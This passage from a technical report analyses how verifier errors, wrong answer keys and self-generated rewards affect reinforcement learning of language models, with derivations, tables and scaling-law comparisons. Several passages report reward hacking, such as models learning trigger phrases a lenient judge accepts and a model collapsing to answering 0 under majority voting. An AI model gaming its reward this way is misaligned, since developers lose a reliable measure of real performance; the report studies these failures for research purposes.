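Gao and colleagues also explain why random errors alone would not produce a peak in true reward. If the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, choosing answers with higher scores raises the expected true reward by a fixed fraction of the increase in score. This fraction is the variance of the true reward divided by the variance of the score. The noise makes optimisation less efficient, but further optimisation still helps. They attribute the fall in true reward mainly to the language model producing responses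 unlike those the reward model was trained on. These two sources of error correspond closely to random and exploitable errors in a verifier.

A KL penalty did not help in these runs. It stopped the model earlier on the same curve without raising the peak, though this result could depend on the training settings.

### What later work has found

Later studies support the rise and fall more firmly than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits *direct alignment* methods, which train on preferences without a separate reward model. But a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

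Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how the amount of preference data limits the gains from optimisation. In their model, the achievable gain grows with the square root of the smaller of K and log M, where K is the allowed KL divergence from the starting model and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once K exceeds roughly log M, moving further from the starting model has no benefit. Doubling the maximum gain then requires raising M to the fourth power. The law fitted their experiments well, but those used best-of-n sampling and a related reweighting method, so it remains to be tested on reinforcement learning runs.

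In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to do creative writing, with language models as judges. Larger judges generally produced better writers, but more accurate judges did not always. A judge that agreed with the reference on 79.2% of test pairs produced a better writer than a later version that agreed on 82.3%. When judges reasoned before giving a verdict, writers with 8 billion parameters peaked at about step 130 and those with 4 billion at about step 320, while smaller ones were still near their best at the end of training. Gao and colleagues had found that the size of the trained model made little difference to where the peak fell, though they compared only two sizes.

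The decline did not always occur. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the pull towards the starting model in runs with a judge that answered directly, the writers moved further from it and scored higher with the reference judge. The reference judge was a language model, and a small check with a different judge was inconclusive, so the rankings may not match human opinion.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to studying an ordinary training run, because its verifier's errors were not deliberately introduced. The verifier was a language model that marked responses against a list of criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as verifier, the trained model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed more often with a panel of reference judges (92%, against 76–82%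 for GPT-4o-mini), the score improved over the same 250 steps and was still rising at the end.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model, in which both a faulty verifier and an exact one scored every rollout. Training with a verifier that accepted explanations too readily lowered the true reward in every repeat of the run, though not always by a statistically significant amount.

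### The reply that many errors are hard to exploit

A systematic false positive does harm only if the model can find and reproduce it. Egashira and colleagues describe a verifier that accepted any response whose length fell within a certain range. Their model had trouble controlling its length that precisely, so in most of these runs the false-positive rate stayed below 0.3 and training was only delayed. But when the range was wide, or was around 300 tokens, the length that responses tended towards anyway, the rate rose to about 0.5 in some runs and accuracy levelled off early.

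Some models never discover a trigger. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the flaw that ruined the other two models did not affect it. But some other errors hurt it more than they hurt those models. Rewarding near-misses made its accuracy fall at every tolerance except the tightest, 0.01%, probably because it could already get close to most answers.

Whether an error is exploitable may also depend on how many prompts share it. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each, as well as the right one. Before training, about 13% of the rewarded answers were wrong. When each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, training cut this share to 2.5%. The share also fell to a very low level when each problem had its own copy of the model, so the drop did not depend on training with the other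 63 problems. In a shared model, though, those problems pushed the wrong answers further down relative to the right ones. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16%, too close to the starting value to count as a clear increase, but at three times the learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points.

This could explain why leaky unit tests did little damage in Zhang's study, described in the previous section, while a judge that accepted the phrase "Thought Process:" ruined the model. A model can exploit a gap in one problem's tests only on that problem, but it can use the phrase on any problem. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and no one has measured the overlap in those experiments. Their result also depends on the learning rate, since at the highest rates training amplified even the errors specific to one problem.

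The reply is a weaker reason for confidence before training begins. Gupta and Joshi warn that tests on a fixed set of answers may understate how many exploitable errors a model will find, although they add that no study has measured this directly during training. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record cannot show whether the accepted answers are right, because the prompts, responses and verdicts look the same either way. A developer therefore needs an independent check of correctness.

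### How far the arithmetic results reach

Egashira and colleagues chose their triggers by hand, and the word-based ones worked every time. Real verifiers are seldom so consistent, and the runs in which "python" worked half the time suggest that consistency matters a great deal. Natural triggers of this kind do exist, since the judge accepted "Thought Process:", but that example doesn't show how common they are.

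All the runs used one task, with answers that are either exactly right or wrong. The models partly learned to answer less randomly. Untrained Qwen scored 20.6% with the sampling settings used in training, but 53.3% when Egashira and colleagues made its sampling less random. A reward for "Certainly" could produce some of that improvement without teaching any arithmetic, so the plateau may be at a different height on harder tasks.

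Egashira and colleagues repeated the main comparison on OLMo3-32B and again saw delay, plateau and collapse in runs of 250 steps, which makes model size less of a concern. The outcomes were also consistent across three random seeds and two other training algorithms. With one of those algorithms, Dr. GRPO, accuracy when near-misses were accepted held steady until about step 200 and then began to slip, so an apparent plateau may not last.

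None of the main runs went past 500 steps, and the learning rate fell towards zero over that period. The plateau from near-misses began too early for this to explain it. Because of the learning rate schedule, it is unclear whether the delayed runs that finished below the clean one would have caught up with longer training.

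## What extra rollouts and extra steps do to each kind of error

The four views partly disagree because they treat compute as a single quantity, although extra rollouts and extra steps have different effects. Whether either one offsets an error depends on whether the same mistake recurs across rollouts and across passes. The calculations for extra rollouts below are original to this report. They follow from the GRPO formula, and some also use formulas from the papers named alongside them.

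### Random errors

Suppose the model solves a prompt half the time, so that a group of G rollouts has G/2 right answers and G/2 wrong ones. The verifier misjudges each rollout independently with probability e, whether the answer is right or wrong. The expected gap between the rewards of right and wrong answers is J, which here equals 1 − 2e. The gap in any one group differs from this by chance. The reward of one rollout has a variance of e(1 − e), and averaging over G/2 rollouts divides the variance by G/2. The gap is the difference between two such averages, so their variances add up:

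variance of the gap = 2 × e(1 − e) / (G/2) = 4e(1 − e) / G

Dividing the expected gap by its standard deviation gives a signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio = J√G / (2√(e(1 − e)))

With eight rollouts, the ratio is 2.1 at 20% error and 0.58 at 40%. Wrong answers receive more rewards than right ones in about 1% of groups at 20% error and in 17% at 40%. Restoring the ratio to 2.1 at 40% error takes 108 rollouts, or 13.5 times as many. The number required is proportional to (1 − J²)/J², so it rises steeply as J shrinks. It is about 24 at 30% error and about 446 at 45%. No number is enough at 50% error, because J is zero.

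The full GRPO update behaves similarly. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that the variance of the update from one prompt shrinks at least in inverse proportion to the number of rollouts, if the model samples them independently and no single rollout can change the update too much. This holds even though GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group.

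Extra rollouts reduce the fluctuations but don't change the expected gap. At 40% error, the average push towards right answers is a third as large as at 20% error (a J of 0.2 against 0.6), whether the group has 8 rollouts or 108. The larger group does make the update steadier, which can speed up learning if it lets the developer raise the learning rate.

Extra steps add to the push itself. Tripling the steps makes up for the slower pace and takes much less compute than using 13.5 times as many rollouts. The random deviations also average out between steps, because the verifier's errors are new each time. After T steps the push has grown T-fold but the typical deviation only √T-fold, so with eight rollouts and 40% error the ratio of push to deviation reaches 5.8 after 100 steps. This assumes that all the steps push the model in the same direction. Since a run may visit each prompt just once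 or twice, that is true only to the extent that what the model learns on one prompt carries over to others.

Larger groups do more for prompts that the model rarely solves. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, give the probability that all the rewards in a group are equal, so that the group has no effect:

s^G + (1 − s)^G

where s is the probability that a rollout earns a reward. With a perfect verifier and a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, only 34% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers, compared with 96% of groups of 64. The extra rollouts turn a mostly wasted prompt into a useful one.

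With 20% error each way, the verifier gives mixed rewards to 88% of groups of eight answers to the same prompt, but 83% of the rewards go to wrong answers. More rollouts do not change that share. Right answers are still more likely than wrong ones to earn a reward, so the average update is in the right direction, but the signal is weak. Sha and colleagues also show that the squared advantages add up to the same total in every group with mixed rewards. A group whose rewards differ only because of the verifier's mistakes therefore has advantages as large overall as one whose rewards reflect real differences between answers.

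Extra rollouts also have effects unrelated to reward errors. Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, trained nine models without adding reward errors, using 4, 8 or 16 rollouts per prompt on easy, medium or hard problems. Average accuracy rose slightly with more rollouts at every level of difficulty. The chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts fell with more rollouts after training on easy problems, rose after training on hard ones, and peaked at eight rollouts after training on medium ones. If a run with noisy rewards improves when a developer uses more rollouts per prompt, a run with clean rewards may therefore get part of the same improvement.

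### Errors that a whole group shares

Averaging within a group works only if the verifier's mistakes differ between rollouts. Plesner and colleagues derive what happens at the other extreme, when one random decision flips the rewards of the whole group. Such a flip reverses every advantage. If it has probability e and A is the clean advantage, the expected advantage is

(1 − e) × A + e × (−A) = (1 − 2e) × A

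At 20% error the average update is 60% of its clean size, and at 40% error it is 20%, which are the same values of J as before. But the advantages in any single group are either all correct or all reversed, and sampling more rollouts for a reversed group only makes its reversed update more precise. Plesner and colleagues caution that GRPO's clipping can break this scaling because it treats positive and negative advantages differently.

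Real errors probably fall somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between the verifier's errors on any two rollouts in a group, G rollouts average out the errors only as well as this number of independent ones:

G / (1 + (G − 1)ρ)

The effective number of rollouts stays below 1/ρ, however large the group is. In the half-solved group, the reward gap equals 1 minus twice the share of misjudged rollouts, so the effective number can replace G in the formula for the signal-to-noise ratio. The table's middle case uses ρ = 0.53, the correlation from *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*

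| Error rate | Rollouts | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.53 | Whole group flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 | 2.1 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 20% | 128 | 8.5 | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 8 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 40% | 128 | 2.3 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

At a correlation of 0.53, sixteen times as many rollouts raise the ratio by only about 5%. The correlation depends heavily on the form of the answer. Xin, who ran the study, found almost none for answers with units, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots, so extra rollouts would average out a checker's errors on units but not on square roots. A partial run with a larger model gave a higher overall correlation, 0.66. Some of this correlation may reflect prompt difficulty.

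The last column of the table is also too pessimistic for a checker whose only fault is rejecting right answers. If it rejects every answer in a group, right or wrong, all the rewards are 0 and the group has no effect. According to Plesner and colleagues' formula for shared errors, a checker that does this to 40% of groups has the same average push as one that flips 20% of them, but it never pushes the model the wrong way.

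Errors shared by all rollouts in a group can average out over extra steps if they are independent from one step to the next. Eight passes over a prompt, with the error drawn separately each time, average out the errors as well as eight independently judged rollouts in one group. For such shared errors, a developer gains more from extra prompts or passes than from larger groups.

The table seems to contradict a result described earlier, in which flipping whole groups reduced the accuracy of Plesner and colleagues' models less than flipping rollouts separately at the same rate. The table covers one group on a prompt the model solves half the time, but those models came to solve most of their problems. When 90% of a model's attempts are correct, flipping whole groups with a probability of 10% leaves 80% of the clean advantage gap. Flipping rollouts separately leaves only 62% in large groups,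 because the scattered errors also raise the standard deviation by which GRPO divides.

A group in which every answer is right produces no update if the rewards are clean or if they all flip together. If each reward instead flips independently with 10% probability, the verifier rejects at least one right answer in 57% of such groups of eight and 97% of such groups of 32, and the update lowers the probability of the rejected answers. Late in training, larger groups can therefore create noisy updates on prompts that would otherwise have produced none.

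### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key can mislead the model only if the model sometimes gives that same wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong key active if the model sometimes produces that answer and inactive if it never does.

When a prompt has an inactive key, every rollout scores 0, so the compute spent on the group is wasted. Sampling more rollouts for that prompt wastes more compute, but training on more prompts can make up for the loss. Getting the same number of usable groups takes 1.25 times as many prompts if 20% have inactive keys, and twice as many if half do.

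Some recipes, such as DAPO, automatically discard groups in which all rewards are equal and sample other prompts until the batch is full. In Sha and colleagues' runs, DAPO generated about 138 rollouts per step to fill a batch of 64. The discarded groups came from prompts that were too easy or too hard, along with any that had bad answer keys. Some of the surplus rollouts were in usable groups that the last refill did not need.

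Inactive keys still lowered scores considerably in Yang and colleagues' experiments. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems and replaced some of the keys with text the model was unlikely to produce. The average score on six maths benchmarks was 44.5% with 10% of the keys replaced, 38.7% with 30% and 36.1% with 50%, compared with 24.8% before training. If inactive keys only waste prompts, further training on correctly labelled prompts should recover the loss. A KL penalty would make this harder, because it keeps pulling the model toward the reference model even when a group's rewards have no effect.

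Extra rollouts make an active key more harmful. Suppose the model gives the wrong key's answer 2% of the time. A larger group is more likely to contain that answer at least once. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that a rewarded rollout's advantage is the square root of the ratio of unrewarded to rewarded rollouts. A single rewarded rollout in a group of G therefore has an advantage of √(G − 1), which increases with group size.

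| Rollouts | Chance of rewarding the wrong answer at least once | Advantage of a single rewarded rollout | Average push towards the wrong answer, relative to 8 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15% | 2.6 | 1 |
| 16 | 28% | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 48% | 5.6 | 1.9 |
| 64 | 73% | 7.9 | 2.3 |

The last column grows more slowly than the two before it because GRPO averages over the group. When k of the G rollouts in a group are rewarded, the push towards the wrong answer is √(k(G − k))/G. The average of this push over all the groups the model might sample is 0.050 for 8 rollouts and 0.115 for 64, and it cannot exceed 0.14 however many rollouts there are.

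The same arithmetic explains why larger groups help on hard prompts with correct keys. A larger group is more likely to include a rare answer that the verifier accepts, and training then raises that answer's probability whether or not it is right. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about a proof that GRPO raises the success rate above the starting model's. The proof holds for any reward of 0 or 1, so GRPO amplifies "whatever the verifier accepts", including false positives. A larger group is also more likely to contain a phrase that triggers an exploitable error.

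Dividing by the standard deviation accounts for most of the increase. Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips this step, would push only about 12% harder towards the wrong answer with 64 rollouts than with 8. But it would also push less hard than GRPO towards a rare right answer when the answer key is correct.

Methods that select useful prompts do not solve the problem of wrong answer keys. They favour prompts with mixed rewards, and a wrong key produces mixed rewards when only some of the rollouts match it. This may be one reason DAPO's practice of discarding groups with equal rewards did not help when Zhu and Kang tried it on data with wrong labels.

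When the answer key is wrong, extra steps on the same prompt keep reinforcing the wrong answer. Each step makes the model more likely to give that answer, so it is rewarded more often on the next. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the wrong answer comes to dominate the model's responses to the prompt as quickly as an equally rare right answer would with a correct key.

That equation leaves out what the model learns from other prompts, which can delay or prevent this. Yang and colleagues trained a model with half the labels wrong and checked whether its most common answer to each training problem was right. At first, this accuracy rose about equally on problems with correct and wrong labels. Later, it kept rising on the correctly labelled problems but lagged on the mislabelled ones. They attribute the early rise to updates from the correctly labelled problems, which also made right answers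 to the mislabelled ones more likely.

Their theorem puts a condition on when right answers gain ground. It assumes that the right answer to a mislabelled problem starts out more likely than the one in the key. Let w be the share of wrong labels, c how strongly an update on a correctly labelled problem helps a mislabelled one, and A₁ and A₂ the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled problems. The average push is

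c(1 − w)A₁ − wA₂

Right answers gain as long as this expression is positive. If c is 0.5 and the advantages are equal, that means fewer than one label in three can be wrong. The number of rollouts appears only in a separate term for random fluctuation, which shrinks with the square root of that number. As with random errors, extra rollouts make the result more predictable but do not change its direction.

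Whether extra steps help may therefore depend on whether the prompts are new. On new prompts, wrong answer keys push the model towards unrelated wrong answers, while correct keys reinforce skills that many prompts share. Over repeated passes, the model can memorise individual wrong answers. This would explain why Zhu and Kang's run on wrong labels peaked near the end of its first pass.

Extra rollouts can do more when the developer uses them to correct the keys. Yang and colleagues' method, online label refinement, replaces a key with the model's most common answer if that answer has stayed the same over several passes and is becoming more common. With inactive keys, it brought the average score to 44.9% at 10% wrong labels, 44.4% at 30% and 44.9% at 50%, which removed almost all of the loss. In theory, the risk of choosing a wrong replacement falls exponentially with the number of rollouts,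 provided the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a wrong answer is the most common, more rollouts make the method more likely to choose it.

### How long training keeps helping

The most detailed evidence on extra steps comes from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, published in April 2026 by Rahman, Shen and colleagues. They trained Qwen and Llama models on maths, science and graph puzzles, using GRPO with 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. The standard run lasted 496 steps. For each run they identified the saturation step, the first step at which the average training reward reaches 99% of its highest value.

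In one set of experiments, each model trained on only eight problems with correct labels, so training repeated each problem about 4,000 times. The table shows how much each model's score on a separate benchmark improved up to the saturation step, and the most it improved afterwards.

| Training task (benchmark) | Model | Saturation step | Gain before (points) | Best further gain after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
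| Maths (MATH-500) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Maths (MATH-500) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Maths (MATH-500) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |
| Science (SCP-Hard) | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 | 1.1 |
| Science (SCP-Hard) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Science (SCP-Hard) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Graph puzzles (Quantum Lock) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
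| Graph puzzles (Quantum Lock) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 10.1 | 7.1 |

In maths, nearly all of the improvement came before saturation, even though the gain after saturation is measured at the best later checkpoint. On graph puzzles, both models kept improving substantially after saturation, so a flat training reward does not always mean that learning has stopped.

Some of the figures are uncertain. An appendix gives Qwen2.5-1.5B's gain on MATH-500 as 42.6 points instead of 32.1. The table also shows negative values for the further gain, which should be impossible because the paper's definition includes the saturation step itself, so the table probably counts only later checkpoints.

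The number of problems made little difference at first. At the step where the eight-problem run saturated, a run on the largest available set, usually 2,048 problems, was generally no better. Llama models needed at least 512 problems to improve much in the end, whereas Qwen models did about as well in maths with eight as with more.

The wrong-key experiments described earlier used 2,048 problems and replaced up to 90% of the keys. Rahman and colleagues took each wrong key from 96 of the model's own responses, so the wrong keys were active from the start. A standard run passes through 2,048 problems about 15 times, which gives the model plenty of time to memorise them.

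With up to 30% wrong keys, most models stayed close to their clean results. The table sets the results at higher rates beside the saturation steps:

| Task | Model family | Saturation step with eight problems | Result with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Qwen | 170–302 | keeps its gains up to 70% |
| Science | Qwen | 161–268 | keeps its gains up to 70% |
| Graph puzzles | Qwen | 150 | gets worse from 50% |
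| Maths | Llama | 55 | gets worse from 50% |
| Science | Llama | 61 | gets worse from 50% |

Some Qwen models improved even when almost all the answer keys were wrong. Under Yang and colleagues' condition, training with 70% wrong labels makes right answers more likely only if the benefit from correctly labelled problems, cA₁, is more than 2.3 times A₂. That is hard to meet, so the Qwen results may come more from skills the models already had, as discussed earlier for other Qwen experiments.

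Slower saturation may go with greater tolerance, but the table does not support a precise threshold. The Qwen model trained on graph puzzles saturated at step 150 and was less tolerant than a Qwen model trained on science, which saturated at step 161. The graph model was also several times larger.

To explain the pattern, Rahman and colleagues had a language model judge whether the reasoning in each response supported its final answer. In maths, Llama's right answers followed from their reasoning much less often than Qwen's did, which is further evidence that Llama was memorising answers. Llama's responses were already more diverse than Qwen's, so sampling a wider range of rollouts is unlikely to solve this problem. The measure depends on the judge, and the agreement between OpenAI's o3 and two other judges was only moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappas of 0.65 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect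 agreement).

### Rewards that the model generates itself

Some methods use no answer key and compute the reward from the model's own responses. This makes more training data easy to get, but the reward changes whenever the model does. Rahman and colleagues cite *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) as earlier evidence that prolonged training on self-generated rewards can lead to reward hacking and a collapse in performance.

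Rahman and colleagues tested two rewards of this kind on 1,024 problems. With majority voting, the model answers each problem 16 times, and the most common answer counts as correct. With self-certainty, a response earns more reward when the model's average confidence in its tokens is higher.

Extra rollouts make a majority vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, which may not be the right one. Suppose the model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time. A majority vote picks the right answer 73% of the time with 9 rollouts and about 95% of the time with 65. If the percentages are reversed, going from 9 to 65 rollouts lowers the chance that the vote picks the right answer from 27% to about 5%.

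Extra steps caused more serious problems. Self-certainty eventually led to collapse in every setting. With this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after about 200 steps of maths training. Majority voting improved only this model, in maths and science. Llama got worse in maths under both rewards while its training reward rose.

Majority voting failed with Qwen2.5-3B in science, where the model improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846 it was giving 0 as the final answer to unrelated problems. In one response, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sugar and then put 0 in the answer box. Because all the rollouts agreed on 0, they all earned the full reward.

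Once every rollout gives the same answer, all advantages are zero, so a longer run could not recover, and voting over more rollouts would produce the same answer key. An experiment that stopped at 496 steps would have ended before this collapse and could have made majority voting look successful.

### Changing the model before training

The difference between Qwen and Llama raises the question of whether a developer can make a model more tolerant of errors before reinforcement learning. Rahman and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B, in maths only. They first continued pre-training some versions of the model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned the models on solutions to 43,500 maths problems, either with long reasoning traces or with only the final solution. Finally, they trained each version with reinforcement learning on eight problems, with majority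 voting, or with 70% of the answer keys wrong.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces delayed saturation and made the model's reasoning support its answers more often. Combined with continued pre-training, it produced the best results in all three settings, including those where the instruction-tuned Llama model had not improved. This is good evidence that the Llama architecture itself did not cause the earlier failures.

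Rahman and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on reasoning traces is necessary and that continued pre-training amplifies its effect. Their results with eight problems and with majority voting fit this conclusion, but their results with wrong keys do not. With 70% wrong keys, reasoning traces alone brought no meaningful improvement. Both versions with continued pre-training improved, including one that had learned only from final solutions, though its gains were modest. Continued pre-training therefore appears to matter more than reasoning traces for tolerating wrong keys.

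By the rule of thumb given earlier, the continued pre-training also took at least 19 times as much compute as a 496-step reinforcement learning run. This assumes that every response in the run reaches the maximum length of 8,192 tokens, for a total of about 2.1 billion generated tokens. Rahman and colleagues did not test whether using the same amount of compute for extra reinforcement learning would have helped the original Llama model, although the model's early saturation suggests that it would not.

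## How to read sublinear returns: slower learning or a lower ceiling

Returns to reinforcement-learning compute diminish even when the verifier makes no mistakes. As a model improves, more of its groups of sampled answers are entirely correct, so it learns nothing from them, and the remaining problems are harder. Flattening in a noisy run is therefore not enough to show that verifier errors are the cause. It is more informative to compare the noisy run with a clean one as both get more compute, because the gap eventually closes if errors only slow learning but not if they lower the ceiling.

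### The sigmoid law

The best-tested description of a training curve comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, which Khatri, Madaan and colleagues published in October 2025. They fit the pass rate R on held-out problems to training compute C with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- **R₀** is the pass rate at the start.
- **A** is the ceiling.
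- **C_mid** is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- **B** sets how steeply the curve rises.

A alone sets the performance ceiling, and C_mid and B describe how efficiently the run approaches it. When compute C is far above C_mid, the gap to the ceiling is proportional to 1/C^B, so if B = 1, each doubling of compute halves the gap.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems. Every 100 steps, Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 answers to each. When they fitted a curve to these pass rates, they usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, because accuracy rises almost in a straight line during roughly the first pass through the data. In their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second half and had a ceiling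 of 0.645.

The same run shows how much a ceiling estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve, even when the data span a thirtyfold range of compute. A power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours put the ceiling at 1.0, although the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power-law estimate to 0.74, while the sigmoid estimate stayed at 0.645.

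The fitted ceiling also varies by chance. It varied by up to 0.015 either way in three repeats of one recipe, and Khatri and colleagues treat 0.02 as the margin of error. A comparison of this kind would not detect a drop of 0.01 caused by reward errors.

### What moved the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues changed one part of the training recipe at a time and compared the fitted curves.

| Change | Effect |
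|---|---|
| GSPO or CISPO, two alternative loss functions, in place of DAPO's | higher ceiling |
| 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer | ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 |
| responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | slower start, higher ceiling |
| more prompts per step | slower start, higher ceiling |
| a larger model | higher ceiling |
| generating rollouts continuously while the model trains | similar ceiling, reached sooner |
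| a different way of normalising advantages | little change |
| 8 to 32 rollouts per prompt, with total rollouts per step fixed | almost no change |

Some changes slow learning at first but raise the ceiling, so the training curves cross. This matters when interpreting noisy runs, because a developer who stopped before the crossing would have picked the worse setting.

The line between ceiling and efficiency is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract lists the choice of training problems among the details that mainly affect efficiency, but when Khatri and colleagues tested dropping already mastered problems on its own, the fitted ceiling rose. After they combined the best choices into one recipe, reversing most of them one at a time barely changed the ceiling. Even the 32-bit arithmetic then made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. The ceiling depends on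 the whole recipe, so a reward error that lowers it in one recipe might only slow learning in another.

None of these experiments varied the verifier's accuracy. Khatri and colleagues graded answers with automatic checkers throughout, and the pass rate probably includes those checkers' mistakes. Their results show that the ceiling can differ between recipes, but not whether reward errors affect it.

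### The log-linear approximation

Many runs end before the curve bends towards its ceiling. Researchers then often use a simpler law, a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

R = R₀ + B_lin log(C/C_ref)

Here R₀ is the score at a chosen reference budget C_ref, and B_lin is the slope. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, show that this line is a local approximation of the sigmoid. The reason is visible in the sigmoid's slope. If s is the share of the total gain already made, the slope against the natural logarithm of C is

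B(A − R₀) × s(1 − s)

The last factor is 0.25 at the midpoint and still 0.21 when the run has made 30% or 70% of its gain, so the middle of the curve is nearly straight.

Cheng and colleagues derive both laws from a mathematical model in which training shifts probability towards valid reasoning strategies. Their error bounds stay below 1% when that probability changes by up to 30 percentage points over the fitted range. The proof assumes a single training prompt and a language model whose skill at carrying out a strategy no longer changes.

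Cheng and colleagues also tested the laws on Qwen3-14B-Base. Over the first 200 steps, the straight line and the sigmoid were often nearly indistinguishable. When they extended training to 350 steps, nearly twice the compute, a run on maths problems stayed closer to the straight line. A second run, on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems, levelled off on several benchmarks, as the sigmoid predicted. A good fit to the first 200 steps did not indicate which would happen.

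The straight line doesn't show whether learning is slower or the ceiling is lower, for two reasons. First, its slope depends on the product of B and A − R₀, so a noisy run with a 20% lower slope could have either a 20% smaller total gain or a 20% lower B. Second, if errors double the compute needed to reach every accuracy, the noisy line runs parallel to the clean one, B_lin log 2 below it, for as long as the approximation holds. Slower learning of this kind would therefore produce a persistent gap of constant size. The same caution applies to the logarithmic term for rollouts in Mitsuhashi and colleagues' formula.

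### Two noisy runs that look alike

The numbers in this example are made up. A clean run follows the sigmoid with R₀ = 0.3, A = 0.8, B = 1 and C_mid = 1. Errors double C_mid to 2 in one noisy run and lower the ceiling, A, to 0.7 in the other, with the remaining parameters unchanged in each.

| Compute | Clean | Doubled C_mid | Gap (points) | Lower ceiling | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
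| 0.25 | 40.0% | 35.6% | 4.4 | 38.0% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 55.0% | 46.7% | 8.3 | 50.0% | 5.0 |
| 4 | 70.0% | 63.3% | 6.7 | 62.0% | 8.0 |
| 16 | 77.1% | 74.4% | 2.6 | 67.6% | 9.4 |
| 64 | 79.2% | 78.5% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 9.8 |

The curves for all three runs flatten. The delayed run learns more slowly than the clean run but gains more between 16 and 64 units of compute, about 4 points compared with about 2.

Early on, whether the gap widens or narrows doesn't distinguish the two cases. Between 0.25 and 1 units it widens in both, by 3.9 and 3.0 points. Between 1 and 4 units it narrows by 1.7 points in the delayed run and widens by 3.0 in the other, a difference of 4.7 points. With 1,000 test problems and one seed per setting, as in Mitsuhashi and colleagues' experiment, a change in the gap that draws on four separate runs has a standard error of about 3 points. The difference is therefore only 1.6 standard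 errors, and this standard error doesn't include random variation in training. Extending the range to 16 units raises the difference to 10.1 points, or more than three standard errors.

The noisy curve alone is even less informative. A run with a ceiling of 0.7, a B of 1.40 and a C_mid of 1.27 matches the delayed run's accuracy at 1 and 4 units of compute. The two curves differ by at most about 1.2 points between those budgets, but by 5.6 points at 16 units.

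Errors could also lower B, which would be even harder to recognise. Suppose the noisy run keeps the ceiling of 0.8 and the C_mid of 1 but has a B of 0.5. Its gap to the clean run is 0 at 1 unit, 6.7 points at 4 and 7.1 at 16, so over a sixteenfold range it looks like a run with a lower ceiling. The gap then shrinks to 4.8 points at 64 units and 2.7 at 256. Below 1 unit, the formula puts the noisy run ahead, so this example is only a sketch of the later part of training. Halving B matches Rad and colleagues' late-training formulas, in which false negatives make wrong answers decline as the inverse of time instead of the inverse square.

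### Accuracy gaps and compute multipliers

An accuracy gap compares two runs at the same compute, whereas a compute multiplier compares them at the same accuracy. The multipliers for the three noisy runs behave very differently:

| Accuracy to reach | Doubled C_mid | Halved B | Lower ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 65% | 2 | 2.3 | 3 |
| 69% | 2 | 3.5 | 11 |
| 75% | 2 | 9 | never reaches it |
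| 79% | 2 | 49 | never reaches it |

For the run with the lower ceiling, the multiplier at accuracy R is (0.8 − R)/(0.7 − R), which grows without limit as R approaches 0.7. Near that ceiling, each doubling of compute adds almost no accuracy to the noisy run, while the clean run passes 70% at 4 units of compute. Below 60% accuracy, however, the run with the lower ceiling has a smaller multiplier than the delayed run, so a developer who measured multipliers only at easy targets would rank the two runs in the wrong order.

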